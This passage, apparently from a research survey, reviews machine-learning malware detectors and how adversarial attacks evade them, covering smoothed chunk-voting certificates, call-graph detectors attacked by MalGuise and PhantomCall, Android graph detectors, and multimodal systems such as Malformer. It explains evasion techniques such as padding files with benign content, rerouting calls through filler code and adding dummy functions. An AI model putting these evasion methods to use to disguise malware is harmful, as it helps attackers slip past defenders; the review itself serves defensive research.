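De-randomised smoothing cuts the file into chunks, classifies each chunk separately and counts the votes. *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied this to MalConv, and accuracy fell only slightly, from 98.61% to 98.18%. The method could certify up to 53.97% of files as correctly classified, depending on the size of the attack.

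Saha and colleagues' guarantee covers alterations in one continuous stretch of the file. Huang and colleagues object that many published attacks change several places at once and can break it. Saha and colleagues tested nine attacks, some outside the guarantee, and found that their detector still resisted them better than MalConv did.

Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, extended the guarantee to inserted content. Inserted bytes normally shift everything after them, changing the contents of all later chunks. To prevent this, the method pads the headers and every section to a whole number of chunks before cutting the file.

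With chunks of $z$ bytes, an insertion of $p$ bytes affects at most $\Delta = \lceil p/z \rceil + 1$ chunks. If $n_m$ chunks vote "malicious" and $n_b$ vote "harmless", the verdict is safe when

$$n_m \ge n_b + \Delta.$$

For overwritten bytes, the margin has to be $2\Delta$, because overwriting a chunk can switch its vote from one side to the other.

If a program has 500 chunks of 512 bytes each, and 450 vote "malicious" and 50 vote "harmless", the margin is 400 votes. Inserting about 200 KB, or 80% of the file's original size, therefore cannot change the verdict. This is far more than random deletion can guarantee. However, once the insertion is as large as the original file, the attacker controls as many votes as the original file has, so no certificate is possible. For MalConv with 512-byte chunks, the share of files with a correct and certified verdict was 93.7% for insertions of 20%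 of the file's size, 85.6% at 50%, 43.1% at 90% and zero at 100%.

Gibert and colleagues also attacked the smoothed detectors directly, using 500 malicious files. The table gives detection rates for four versions of MalConv.

| Version of MalConv | Unaltered files | 4 KB inserted after the headers | GAMMA, with limited size | Several attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.2% | 35.6% | 26.2% | 33.0% |
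| Random filler | 97.6% | 49.2% | 24.2% | 25.0% |
| Random deletion | 97.8% | 77.2% | 91.8% | 66.0% |
| Chunk voting | 96.8% | 96.6% | 96.2% | 85.2% |

Chunk voting did much better than the alternatives, although the comparison may be unfair to random deletion. Gibert and colleagues report deleting 3% of the bytes, while Huang and colleagues tested rates of 90% and above. At 3%, the formula for random deletion doesn't guarantee robustness to even a one-byte change.

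#### When the harmless content outvotes the malware

The benchmark results are very different. This table shows each network's robustness score R without smoothing and with three kinds of smoothing.

| Network | No smoothing | Fixed-size chunks | Random deletion | Random filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBDnn | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| MalConv | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| NGramConv | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
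| AvastConv | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Smoothing made the two more robust networks worse. It mostly helped the two weakest ones, but not by enough to make them useful.

The size of the insertions can explain most of the disagreement. Gibert and colleagues limited how much content GAMMA could add relative to the original file, while the benchmark allowed it to add megabytes. Suppose a detector takes a majority vote over 32 KB chunks, a size Ponte and colleagues give as an example. A 500 KB program fills 16 chunks, and 2 MB of content from harmless software fills 64 more. Even if the detector recognises all 16 original chunks as malicious, they are outvoted 64 to 16. Each chunk's classification may be reasonable, since the added chunks came from harmless programs.

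Random deletion has the same problem. In this example, four fifths of the bytes in the enlarged file are harmless, so about four fifths of any random selection will be harmless too.

These results are consistent with the certificates, which never covered such large insertions. Gibert and colleagues had pointed out the weakness themselves and measured a marked fall in detection once the added content was as large as the original file. Three of them, including Daniel Gibert, also worked on the benchmark, so chunk voting's low ranking did not come from a rival team.

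Research on certificates has continued. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) aims at metamorphic malware, which rewrites its own code, instead of at inserted blocks.

### How far to trust the ranking

The robustness score depends heavily on very large insertions because every byte of budget counts equally. Suppose the largest alteration is 10 MB. A detector that misses every file with up to 1 MB of changes and catches 90% of the files beyond that scores 0.81. Another that catches every file up to 1 MB and only 10% beyond that scores 0.19, yet a defender who mostly faces small alterations should choose it. The attacks on the DOS header and after the headers, which alter 4 KB or less, would together cover less than 0.05% of the scale.

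This weighting is defensible, since an attacker can often add megabytes with little effort. But the curves behind the score are more useful, because they show at which sizes a detector fails and a single number can't. On the curves, the boosted trees do better than BBDnn until the insertions reach a few megabytes, even though their scores are nearly equal (0.80 and 0.79).

The certified detectors also faced an easier test, with only files optimised against other detectors, because attacking them directly would have taken too much computing power. Their poor results are more convincing for this reason, since they would probably have scored even lower under direct attack. However, the comparison by Gibert and colleagues under small, direct attacks still holds, and chunk voting won it easily.

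Some certified detectors are also robust partly because they flag benign files as malware. BBDnn with random filler has the third-highest robustness score of all 30 detectors, but its F1 on unaltered files is only 0.67, lower than the score of about 0.70 that a detector would get by flagging every one of those files.

Boosted trees look far weaker in Košťál and Jureček's experiments, which tested the EMBER classifier, a boosted-tree model like the benchmark's winner. In both of their collections, more than 92% of the malicious files that the classifier had caught evaded it after being altered.

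Several differences made evasion easier in their test. They ran six attack set-ups on each file and kept the best result. Three of the set-ups optimised directly against the EMBER classifier, using a wider range of changes than the benchmark allowed. They chose a stricter threshold, meant to flag fewer than 0.1% of harmless files. They also didn't check whether the altered programs still worked.

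Even so, in one of the collections GAMMA lowered the trees' scores more than any other attack did, although it had optimised its files against MalConv. Those files grew by more than 1,000% on average. The trees' first place therefore shows that they withstood three particular attacks better than the other 29 detectors, not that they are hard to evade.

Newer training data may help more than a different design. Košťál and Jureček also tried the boosted trees that Joyce and colleagues had trained on files from 2023 and 2024. This model caught 97.6% of the unaltered malware in the first collection, compared with 42.1% for the older model, and attacks against it had a fairly low success rate. It did much worse on 6,315 malicious files in the newer dataset that every antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal had missed at first. These files are a useful complement to the benchmark because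 they came from real malware authors rather than a research tool.

The benchmark omits some of the most relevant competitors. Ponte and colleagues left out adversarial training, in which a detector learns from altered malware, because the fastest published method needed 5.7 days for three passes over fewer than 300,000 files, half as many as they used. They excluded detectors based on program graphs because packed or obfuscated code often defeats the tools that extract the graphs, and the best tools are expensive. They also left out dynamic detectors, which take substantial resources to run. An attacker who only adds sections that never execute would not change the behaviour that these detectors analyse.

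## Detectors that read a program's call graph

Adding megabytes of unused content to a file defeated most of the detectors that Ponte and colleagues tested. It should be much less effective against a detector that ignores the raw bytes and analyses how the program's code is organised. Their benchmark did not include such detectors, so the evidence about them comes from other papers.

### From a graph to a verdict

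A program's code is divided into functions, each of which does a particular job and can call other functions. In a function-call graph, every function is a node, and an arrow runs from each function to the functions it calls. In ransomware, for example, a function that searches for documents might call another that encrypts them.

A control-flow graph represents a single function. Its nodes are basic blocks, which are runs of instructions that always execute in order, and its arrows show which block can follow which. A function with one "if" test typically has four blocks: the code before the test, the two alternatives, and the code that runs after either one. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025), a survey of graph-based detectors, also describes graphs of API calls, system calls and network traffic.

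*MalGraph* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2022) combines the two kinds of code graph in a Windows malware detector of the same name. Windows and standard-library functions have well-known names, so MalGraph identifies the 10,000 most common ones by name. The programmer's own functions usually lose their names during compilation, so MalGraph describes each one by its control-flow graph, and each block in that graph by 11 counts, such as the number of calls, arithmetic instructions and text strings.

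A graph neural network then lets every block take in information from its neighbours. If $h_i^{(t)}$ is the list of numbers that describes block $i$ after $t$ rounds, and $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours, then

$$h_i^{(t)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(W_1 h_i^{(t-1)} + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} W_2 h_j^{(t-1)}\Big).$$

The network learns the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ in training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. After two rounds, a block's numbers also reflect blocks two steps away. For each position in the list, MalGraph keeps the highest value across all the blocks in a function, which gives one list of 200 numbers per function. It then repeats the process on the function-call graph, with functions in place of blocks, and turns the final 200 numbers into a probability that the program is malicious.

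### Why call graphs looked hard to fool

Appending bytes to a file adds no functions or calls, so it leaves both graphs unchanged. Ling and colleagues argued that an attacker could not easily change the graphs without changing what the program does. More recently, *HiGraph* (2025), which introduced a large collection of program graphs, similarly describes the patterns these graphs capture as resilient to common obfuscation.

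On unaltered files, MalGraph caught 96.45% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while boosted trees using EMBER features caught 83.53%. Versions of MalGraph that used only the function-call graph or only the control-flow graphs caught about 60%. However, the harmless files came from a Windows 10 machine with about 3,000 popular software packages, the kind of narrow source Raff and colleagues had warned about.

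MalGraph tested robustness with an attack adapted from a 2020 evasion contest, using up to 1,000 malicious files that each detector had caught. With 50 attempts per file and a 1% false positive rate, 9.2% of the files evaded MalGraph, compared with nearly 100% for the boosted trees and 86.5% for a copy of MalConv. At a 0.1% false positive rate, 24.1% evaded MalGraph.

The contest attack made general changes to Windows files and did not specifically target call structure, so the test didn't measure how well an attack aimed at call structure might work. MAGIC, a detector that reads only control-flow graphs, lost detection of 93.0% of its files under the same attack, so reading a graph was not enough to make a detector robust.

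### MalGuise: rerouting existing calls

*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presented MalGuise, an attack that targets code structure. MalGuise reroutes a few of a program's calls through added code that has no net effect. This splits blocks of code and changes the links between them, but the program still makes the same calls. The filler instructions can take up at most 5% of the original file size.

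The attack is black-box. The attacker sees the detector's score in the main version and only its verdict in a stricter version. Ling and colleagues tested the attack on 10,000 malicious files. The last column of the table is derived from the two columns before it.

| Detector | False positive rate | Detection before | Evasion rate | Detection after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalGraph | 1% | 99.3% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
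| MalGraph | 0.1% | 92.8% | 97.8% | 2.1% |
| MAGIC | 1% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| MAGIC | 0.1% | 89.3% | 99.4% | 0.5% |
| MalConv | 1% | 99.2% | 34.4% | 65.1% |
| MalConv | 0.1% | 86.5% | 97.4% | 2.3% |

The attack worked almost as well when the attacker could see only the detector's verdicts, and 96.8% of the files still evaded MalGraph at the 1% rate. A smaller share evaded MalConv at that rate, but this rose to 97.8% when the team chose filler instructions that had worked well against it.

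More than 98% of the files that evaded detection had four or fewer altered blocks. The attack added filler to change the contents of blocks and rerouted calls to change the links between them. Either change alone got fewer than 5% of files past MalGraph or MAGIC, so the attack depended on combining them.

To check that the altered malware still worked, the team ran a random tenth of the evasive files in a sandbox and compared their sequences of API calls with those of the originals. Malware often behaves a little differently on each run, so they ran the original files twice and set a limit that covered 99.5% of the differences between the two runs. Between 91.7% and 93.5% of the altered files stayed within the limit. For MalGraph at the 1% rate, this means roughly 90% of the malware it had detected became both evasive and functional.

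The check applies the same limit to every program, and the originals whose behaviour varies most between runs determine that limit. A program that normally behaves the same way every time could therefore lose part of its behaviour and still pass.

### PhantomCall: adding functions to the graph

MalGuise changes the control-flow graphs but adds no functions to the function-call graph. *PhantomCall* (2026) describes an attack that changes both. The attack reroutes calls similarly to MalGuise, but also adds calls to new functions that run and return without affecting anything else. Each new function adds a node and an arrow to the function-call graph.

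The experiment targeted the detectors MalConv, MalGraph and SAFE+GNN. SAFE+GNN reads only the function-call graph and describes each function by a summary of its instructions. The experiment used Windows malware from 2025 and included only files that the targeted detector had caught. The attacker could see the detector's scores. The table compares the evasion rates of MalGuise and the best version of PhantomCall.

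| Detector | False positive rate | MalGuise | PhantomCall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 1% | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| MalConv | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| MalGraph | 1% | 82.2% | 96.9% |
| MalGraph | 0.1% | 91.1% | 96.8% |
| SAFE+GNN | 1% | 0.9% | 85.0% |
| SAFE+GNN | 0.1% | 1.9% | 97.4% |

SAFE+GNN resisted MalGuise almost completely because MalGuise left most of the detector's input unchanged. Removing the new functions from PhantomCall while keeping the rerouting lowered its evasion rate against SAFE+GNN at the 1% rate from 85.0% to 0.1%. Against MalGraph, the same change lowered the evasion rate only from 94.3% to 84.1%, so most of the evasion there came from changes to the control-flow graphs.

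The way SAFE+GNN summarises a program explains its weakness. It averages over all functions. If a program has $n$ functions with average $m$, and the attacker adds $k$ functions with average $d$, the new average is roughly

$$\frac{n\,m + k\,d}{n + k}.$$

With 1,000 original functions and 3,000 added ones, three quarters of the average comes from the attacker's functions. Chunk voting had the same problem with large insertions. In a smaller test, adding a few functions at each altered call got 3.8% of files past SAFE+GNN, while adding thousands got 84.2% past. In the main test, files that evaded SAFE+GNN grew by a median of 16.5% at the 1% rate, while files that evaded MalConv or MalGraph grew by less than half a percent.

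MalGraph averages over a function's neighbours before it takes the maximum, so an added function can weaken a sign of malware that was already in the graph. If a function's only neighbour has a value of 0.9 and an attacker adds two neighbours with a value of 0, the average falls to 0.3. In MalConv, by contrast, padding could not lower a maximum. MalGraph's equations allow this weakening, but PhantomCall did not test how much it contributed to evasion.

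The 100% evasion rate against MalConv at the stricter 0.1% rate is based on very few files. Among the malware files from 2025 that were small enough for MalConv, it caught 3,662 at the 1% rate but only 559 at the 0.1% rate, so at the stricter setting it missed at least 84% of them before any alteration. MalGraph's detections fell much less, from 3,234 to 2,605.

A sandbox check like the one for MalGuise found that 86–97% of the evasive files kept their behaviour, depending on the detector and threshold. It covered 1,706 files and excluded malware that made fewer than 20 API calls before alteration. Of the 147 files that failed the check, 83 made almost no API calls after alteration.

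The attack leaves traces, but they are hard to use for detection. All of the altered files had executable code outside the usual section, but so did 9.5% of harmless programs. A narrower rule, which also required that none of the functions there call any others, caught 99.9% of the altered files and flagged only 0.1% of harmless ones. When the attackers made the new functions call each other, the rule caught 10.5% of the altered files, but the evasion rate against SAFE+GNN also fell from 85.0% to 50.7% at the 1% false positive rate.

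### An Android detector that fused a graph with permissions

Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues studied a different kind of graph in *IoT-based Android Malware Detection Using Graph Neural Network With Adversarial Defense* (2025; journal version first online in 2022). The graph's nodes are API functions, and a link joins two functions if they occur in the same block of an app's code. A GraphSAGE network, the same type of graph neural network that MalGraph uses, condenses the graph into 32 numbers. The best detector combined these numbers with the app's permissions and intents in a convolutional network.

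The attack, VGAE-MalGAN, trains a generator to add nodes and links to a malicious app's graph until a substitute detector classifies the graph as harmless. The attack keeps all the original links and adds only links that occur in some app in the dataset. The attacker knows which features the target detector uses and, in the main test, has its full dataset, but the only output the attacker sees from that detector is its verdicts.

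On CICMalDroid 2020, a collection of Android apps, the detection rate fell from 97.2% to 11.3% for GraphSAGE alone and from 98.6% to 47.7% for the fused detector. On Drebin, another collection, the fused detector's rate fell from 91.1% to 65.6%.

The fused detector did better than the graph alone, but under attack it did worse than permissions and intents alone. Using only permissions and intents, which the attack didn't change, the convolutional network caught 97.4% of the malware in CICMalDroid. Adding the graph raised the detection rate by about one percentage point on unaltered apps but lowered it by about 50 points under attack. The fused network had learned to depend on the graph so much that the intact permissions and intents from the manifest couldn't correct it.

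Yumlembam and colleagues' feature-space attack generated graphs, not apps. Keeping the original links doesn't prove that someone could build a working app with all the added ones. However, working apps can also fool graph detectors. In *Black-box Adversarial Example Attack towards FCG Based Android Malware Detection*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) modified the apps themselves by inserting calls that never execute, and reported an average evasion rate above 99.9% across 32 detectors.

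### What retraining on an attack can show

Yumlembam and colleagues then added generated graphs, labelled as malware, to the training data. The retrained fused detector reached 97.9% accuracy and a 98.5% detection rate on CICMalDroid, nearly the same as before the attack. But they don't say whether the test included attacked graphs. If it contained only unmodified apps, the result shows that retraining did little harm to normal detection, but not whether it made the detector more robust to attack.

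Testing the new detector on attacked graphs from the same generator that produced its training graphs would not show whether the weakness remains, because a detector can learn to recognise what one generator tends to add. A better test would run the attack again with the generator trained against the new detector.

The Windows studies did repeat their attacks after retraining. Ling and colleagues retrained the detectors on MalGuise files, but new MalGuise attacks still succeeded on 55.3% of files against MalGraph, 83.1% against MAGIC and 50.7% against MalConv. The PhantomCall team trained each detector further on 300 altered and 300 harmless files. The evasion rate fell only to 82.7% for MalGraph and 81.0% for MalConv, but to 26.3% for SAFE+GNN. Retraining helped in every case, but much less than the recovered accuracy on Android might suggest.

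### A detector that MalGuise rarely fooled

MalGuise did much worse against AdvDA, a detector designed to keep up as malware changes, in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, April 2026). Each month AdvDA retrains on older labelled files and 500 newer ones, and learns features that look alike in both groups. Although AdvDA had no defence against attacks, MalGuise got only 12.9% of files past it on average, over five months and false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The same attack code got more than 90% of files past MalConv.

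AdvDA doesn't read call graphs, so its resistance to MalGuise doesn't help the detectors that do. It classifies byte images with a ResNet-18 pretrained on photographs. Li and colleagues suggest that MalGuise changes only small, scattered parts of the image, which have little effect on the network because it relies on overall patterns. The step that makes old and new malware look alike may smooth out the changes further. The score then hardly changes, which gives the attacker little guidance on what to try next.

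The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't separate the effect of the image network from that of the monthly adaptation. In the benchmark by Ponte and colleagues, small changes were enough to defeat the image detector, which used the same type of network, so such networks don't always ignore small changes.

The 12.9% may also be too optimistic. AdvDA caught only 70.3% of unaltered malware. The attack test used only files that all nine detectors in the study had caught, including one that caught just 31.3%, so these were the most obviously malicious files and probably the hardest to disguise. The undefended detector also failed completely against a white-box, feature-space attack that made tiny changes to the image's pixels.

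Li and colleagues trained AdvDA on examples of each attack. The table shows averages, with the pixel changes at the smaller of the two sizes they tested.

| Altered examples used in training | Evasion by MalGuise | Evasion by pixel changes | Detection of unaltered malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 100% | 70.3% |
| MalGuise, newer malware only | 5.1% | 100% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise, older and newer malware | 3.2% | 100% | 31.3% |
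| Pixel changes, newer files only | 15.0% | 28.6% | 68.4% |
| Pixel changes, older and newer files | 13.8% | 3.2% | 66.6% |

Altering only the newer malware was the better choice against MalGuise. Altering the older malware as well added two percentage points of robustness, but it more than halved normal detection and took 77 times as long as ordinary training. Li and colleagues think this is because MalGuise's changes are specific to each file, so the altered older files resembled neither ordinary malware nor the newer files. Pixel changes follow a more general pattern, and training on older files altered this way carried over to newer ones.

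Training against one attack did not reliably protect against the other. Detectors trained against small pixel changes were also vulnerable to larger ones, and at least 76% of files evaded them when the permitted change was four times as large.

Li and colleagues propose running two detectors, each trained on a different attack, and treating a file as malware if either detector flags it. They haven't built this system, and they note that it could raise more false alarms.

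## Malformer and other multimodal designs

An attack on the graph alone cut detection by half in Yumlembam and colleagues' Android detector, although the permissions and intents stayed intact. Researchers have kept adding modalities anyway, mostly because doing so tends to raise accuracy on unaltered files. *Malformer* (Howard, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) presents a Windows detector of the same name that uses more modalities than most, converting every program into an image, text, a graph and audio.

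### One program as image, text, graph and sound

The image is 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and uses up to the first 3.1 million bytes of the file. Every three consecutive bytes set the red, green and blue values of one pixel. If the file is shorter, zeros fill the remaining space.

Malformer uses the program's code as its text input. It disassembles the main code section with Radare2 and replaces specific registers and numbers with general labels to keep the vocabulary small.

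The graph also comes from Radare2, which reports the calls that each function makes. Malformer turns it into a list by following the calls outwards, level by level, and recording each function the first time it appears. The list doesn't show which function called which. Windows functions appear in it by name, so it overlaps with the imports in EMBER features. In the example that Howard and colleagues print, the first names after the entry point belong to start-up code that Microsoft's compiler adds to programs, so part of this input may describe the compiler rather than the malware.

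Malformer creates its audio input by treating each pair of bytes in the file as one sample of a sound wave, which lets a network designed for speech process the bytes. The audio lasts 10 seconds at 16,000 samples per second, so it covers the first 320,000 bytes.

Four transformers condense these inputs. A transformer is a neural network that compares every part of its input with every other part, so it can connect instructions or bytes that are far apart. A Vision Transformer processes the image in small patches, two copies of RoBERTa, a language model, process the text and the function list, and WavLM, a model pretrained on speech, processes the sound. Each copy of RoBERTa accepts at most 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Most programs have far more instructions than that, so the text encoder probably processes only the beginning of the code.

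Malformer then combines the four summaries by intermediate fusion, placing them end to end and passing them to a small network that outputs the verdict. Howard and colleagues also tried adding an attention layer so the network could weigh the parts of the combined summary against each other, but simple joining worked best.

During training, each encoder also has a classifier of its own, so that it learns something useful by itself. The quantity that training minimises is

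$$\mathcal{L}_t = 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_E + \sum_{m} \lambda_m^{(t)} \mathcal{L}_m,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_E$ is the error of the joint verdict, $\mathcal{L}_m$ is the error of input $m$'s own classifier, and the four weights $\lambda_m^{(t)}$ add up to 0.8. The image starts with a weight of 0.65 and the sound with 0.15, because in early trials the text and graph encoders overfitted before the image encoder had finished learning. Those two weights already use up the 0.8, so the text and the graph start at zero and at first learn only through the joint verdict.

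After each pass over the training data, the weights shift towards the inputs with the highest error. Howard and colleagues call this weighting adaptive, but each step keeps 99% of the old weights, so the image's weight would still have been around 0.6 when accuracy levelled off after about 10 passes.

### What four inputs gain over one

Howard and colleagues used two datasets. They collected the smaller one themselves, keeping only programs that yielded all four inputs, and used 8,870 programs for training and 1,000 for testing. The larger one is a public collection of 201,549 programs, including some that Radare2 could not fully analyse. They set aside a tenth of it for testing. Half of the programs in each test set were malicious.

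Malformer was compared with detectors that each used only one of its inputs, and with three other detectors: MalConv2, Orthrus and MIDALF. MalConv2 is a successor to MalConv that can read much longer files and relate distant parts of them. Orthrus (Gibert, Mateu and Planes, 2020) uses convolutional networks to learn features from a program's bytes and its assembly instructions, then fuses those features. MIDALF (Ismail and colleagues, 2025) converts a program into an image and a spectrogram (a picture of a sound's frequencies over time), classifies each, and combines the two scores by logistic regression, a form of late fusion.

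| Detector | Input | Accuracy, small dataset | Accuracy, large dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformer | all four | 97.1% | 98.3% |
| MalConv2 | raw bytes | 95.4% | 97.7% |
| Single encoder | graph | 94.2% | 94.6% |
| Single encoder | image, in continuous strips | 92.0% | 95.4% |
| Single encoder | image, in square patches | 89.2% | 90.9% |
| Single encoder | text | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| Single encoder | sound | 93.0% | 92.9% |
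| MIDALF | image and sound | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Orthrus | bytes and instructions | 91.3% | 81.6% |

In the two rows for images, using continuous strips instead of square patches raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points on the large dataset. This supports the earlier explanation of why image detectors struggle, since a square patch combines bytes from 32 different rows of the picture, while a strip contains bytes that were adjacent in the file.

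The graph alone outperformed both two-modality systems, Orthrus and MIDALF, on both datasets, as did every other input used alone except the image in square patches. Malformer's lead over the two systems can't come only from having more modalities, so better encoders must account for much of it. Orthrus was also at a disadvantage because it was designed to sort malware into families, and it used so much memory that on one of the two machines it could train on only one file at a time.

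Malformer outscored the graph model by 2.9 points on the small dataset and 3.7 on the large one, according to the tables in *Malformer* (its text gives 2.8 and 3.3). The comparison on the large dataset isn't quite fair, because the graph model's score covers only files with all four inputs, while Malformer's covers the whole test set. On files with all four inputs, Malformer reached 97.8%, about 3 points better than the graph model. It beat MalConv2, which reads only raw bytes, by just 0.6 points on the large dataset.

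Oddly, Malformer did better on files with a missing input, with 99.6% accuracy without the text and 99.3% without the graph. Howard and colleagues conclude that the text makes the system robust when graph extraction fails, but a network could also do well on these files just by learning which blank input goes with which label. In the large dataset, 96% of the 16,962 programs that yielded a graph but no text were malicious, and 82% of the 27,348 that yielded text but no graph were harmless. That pattern might not hold for another collection, and an attacker might be able to change it.

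### Removing inputs from a trained Malformer

Howard and colleagues also blanked out inputs in the trained system. Accuracy on the large dataset fell from 98.3% to 97.9% without the image, 96.4% without the text, 95.0% without the graph and 94.2% without the sound. They take this as evidence that Malformer can withstand attacks that disable a single modality.

Removing two inputs hurt performance more, and the size of the drop depended heavily on which two were removed. Malformer reached 93.1% with only the image and sound, but 78.9% with only the text and sound, although separate networks trained on text alone and sound alone had reached 93.7% and 92.9%. The fused network could not use these two good sources of evidence properly because it had learned to interpret them together with the other inputs.

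A missing input is also much easier to handle than a misleading one. Howard and colleagues removed the image by setting the encoder's output to zero, which resembles a condition Malformer was trained on. When they instead gave the encoder an image made entirely of zeros or ones, it strongly skewed the verdict. They suspect that the network had learned to use the zeros that pad images of short files as a clue to file size. So although removing the image lowers performance by 0.4 points, an image with unusual content can still change the verdict substantially, and an attacker would supply such content on purpose.

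### Files from another collection

Howard and colleagues also trained the detectors on the large dataset and tested them on 18,872 programs from their own collection, two thirds of them malicious. The last column can be calculated from the other two and the proportion of malicious files.

| Detector | Accuracy | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformer | 68.2% | 88.2% | 72% |
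| Orthrus | 67.6% | 70.2% | 38% |
| MIDALF | 57.0% | 74.9% | 79% |
| MalConv2 | 51.6% | 64.1% | 73% |

Howard and colleagues emphasise Malformer's high detection rate and suggest that it learned more transferable patterns. But Malformer also flagged almost three quarters of the harmless programs. A detector that flagged everything would have scored 66.7% accuracy, only slightly less than Malformer. Orthrus, the weakest system on the large dataset, was best here at telling malware from harmless programs.

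The harmless programs in this test came mainly from a clean Windows 10 installation, and the rest from a public software archive. The false alarms resemble those of Canale's MalConv, which flagged harmless programs because they were built with an unfamiliar compiler. Using four modalities didn't prevent such errors, perhaps because a compiler leaves traces in all four.

### Multimodal detectors for Android

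Android researchers used multimodal designs earlier. *A Multimodal Deep Learning Method for Android Malware Detection Using Various Features* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector that groups seven kinds of features into five inputs. A separate network processes each input, and a final network merges the results.

*Chimera* (2020), by de Oliveira and Sassi, is one of the few designs that use an app's runtime behaviour. An ordinary neural network processes the app's permissions and intents, a convolutional network processes a greyscale image of its compiled code, and a transformer processes the sequence of system calls it makes when run. Chimera then combines the three networks' outputs. *DMLDroid* (Doan, Tien and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 90.9% for Chimera.

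Gao and colleagues (2023) designed CorDroid to resist obfuscation, the disguising of code to make it harder to analyse. A graph neural network processes the calls around sensitive functions, and an image network processes a table of how often one type of instruction follows another. CorDroid combines their predictions in a vote weighted by confidence, and its F1 score was 97.9%. A design by X. Li and colleagues (2025) uses attention to link a colour image of the compiled code with the source code around sensitive API calls, and reaches 98.3% accuracy.

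*Multimodal Deep Learning for Android Malware Classification* (Arrowsmith, Susnjak and Jang-Jaccard, 2025) shows the benefit of a second modality most clearly. It sorts apps into five categories, four of them malicious, which is harder than separating malware from harmless apps. A simple image network reached 83.1% accuracy and a graph network 80.6%, while a small network trained on both sets of predictions reached 88.3%. The best pair reached 90.6%. The gain came from adding a different kind of evidence, since adding two more networks that used the same image and graph brought no further improvement.

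Arrowsmith and colleagues got their best results from late fusion, whereas Malformer scored 81.2% on the small dataset when its four classifiers voted, against 97.1% for the joint network. These findings are compatible because Arrowsmith and colleagues trained a network to combine the predictions, while a plain vote has no learned weights for the classifiers.

Adding a modality can also fail completely. Arifin, Rahman and Eisty (2026), in *Integrating APK Image and Text Data for Enhanced Threat Detection*, used the language model Llama 2 to summarise each app's permissions and other text. They then gave the summary and an image of the app to CLIP, a model that measures how well pictures and texts match. CLIP classified every app as harmless, which gave it an accuracy of 50%. Image networks reached up to 97% on the full collection of 8,342 apps.

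The CLIP test used only 34 pairs of images and texts, and Arifin and colleagues did not train CLIP for the task, so the result is weak evidence about multimodal detection in general. The score is still surprisingly bad, given that Llama 2's summaries may have revealed the answer. Llama 2 was prompted for signs of malice in the malicious apps and signs of harmlessness in the harmless ones.

### Few of these systems have faced an attack

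Almost all the figures so far come from unaltered files. Howard and colleagues leave adversarial testing of Malformer to future work, and Arifin and colleagues measured only ordinary accuracy. Doan and colleagues list seven earlier Android detectors and mark adversarial resilience as "N/A" for five of them, including Chimera, CorDroid and the design by X. Li and colleagues. CorDroid was tested on obfuscated apps, but obfuscation is a weaker test because nobody optimises it against the detector's classifications.

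Yumlembam and colleagues attacked their own multimodal Android detector, which combines a graph with permissions and intents. Doan and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they write that no existing work had rigorously tested such a detector against adversarial attacks. They cite the earlier attack, but their table lists the detector's input as a call graph only. They also attacked their own three-modality detector, DMLDroid, and reported that it kept more than 98% accuracy.

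Howard and colleagues report an adversarial result for only one of the Windows systems compared here, MIDALF. It detected 95.1% of samples produced by a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to create samples that another can't tell from real ones. That is a good result if the generator trained against MIDALF and its output still worked as malware. If the generator trained against another detector, the figure measures only how well the attack transferred to MIDALF.

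### Why several modalities might resist attack

The argument for multimodality as protection is that an attacker has to fool every part of the detector with the same file. If three detectors each miss half of the altered files, their misses are independent, and the system flags a file whenever any of the three does, only one altered file in eight gets through ($0.5^3 = 0.125$). A change that makes one modality look harmless may also fail to disguise another, or make it look more suspicious.

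Some of the evidence from single detectors fits this. Files that Salman and colleagues altered to fool one detector usually had little effect on the others, and MalGuise fooled MalGraph far more often than it did SAFE+GNN. Flagging every file that either graph detector caught would have stopped nearly all of the MalGuise files.

The protection from using several modalities depends on how the detector combines their verdicts. Most multimodal detectors weigh all the evidence together, so an attacker only needs to lower the combined score. For example, if a detector averages four scores and flags any file above 0.5, a malicious file that scores 0.9 on all four is caught. An attacker who lowers two of those scores to 0 brings the average down to 0.45, and the file passes even though the other two scores are still 0.9. Flagging a file when any one modality looks malicious avoids this problem but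 produces more false alarms. Four detectors that each flag a different 1% of harmless files would together flag 4%.

### How modalities can fail together

The calculation also assumed that the detectors' misses were unrelated, which is unlikely when the modalities come from the same bytes. Malformer's inputs share data and tools, although Howard and colleagues describe the four as orthogonal, meaning that each offers an independent view. The sound contains the first 320,000 bytes of the file, and the image contains those same bytes. The text and the graph both depend on Radare2, which produced neither for 15,397 programs in the large dataset. For those programs, Malformer had only two encodings of the raw bytes.

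Even without an attacker, detectors tend to fail on the same files. On the large dataset, Malformer misclassified 1.7% of the programs and MalConv2 misclassified 2.3%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 0.04% of programs, but both were wrong on 0.67%, roughly 17 times as many. Combining the two raised accuracy from 98.3% to at most 98.5%.

Because the modalities share bytes, an attacker may not need a separate change for each one. A single change won't necessarily work against every encoder, though, since each network responds to different patterns. PhantomCall's method worked against both MalGraph and SAFE+GNN, although it optimised the files for each detector separately.

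Doan and colleagues also warn that simply joining the modalities' summaries, as Chimera and Malformer do, can produce a network that relies mainly on one modality. Training lowers the error on ordinary files, so if one modality is enough to classify most of them, the network may learn little from the rest. An attacker then has to manipulate only that modality to evade detection.

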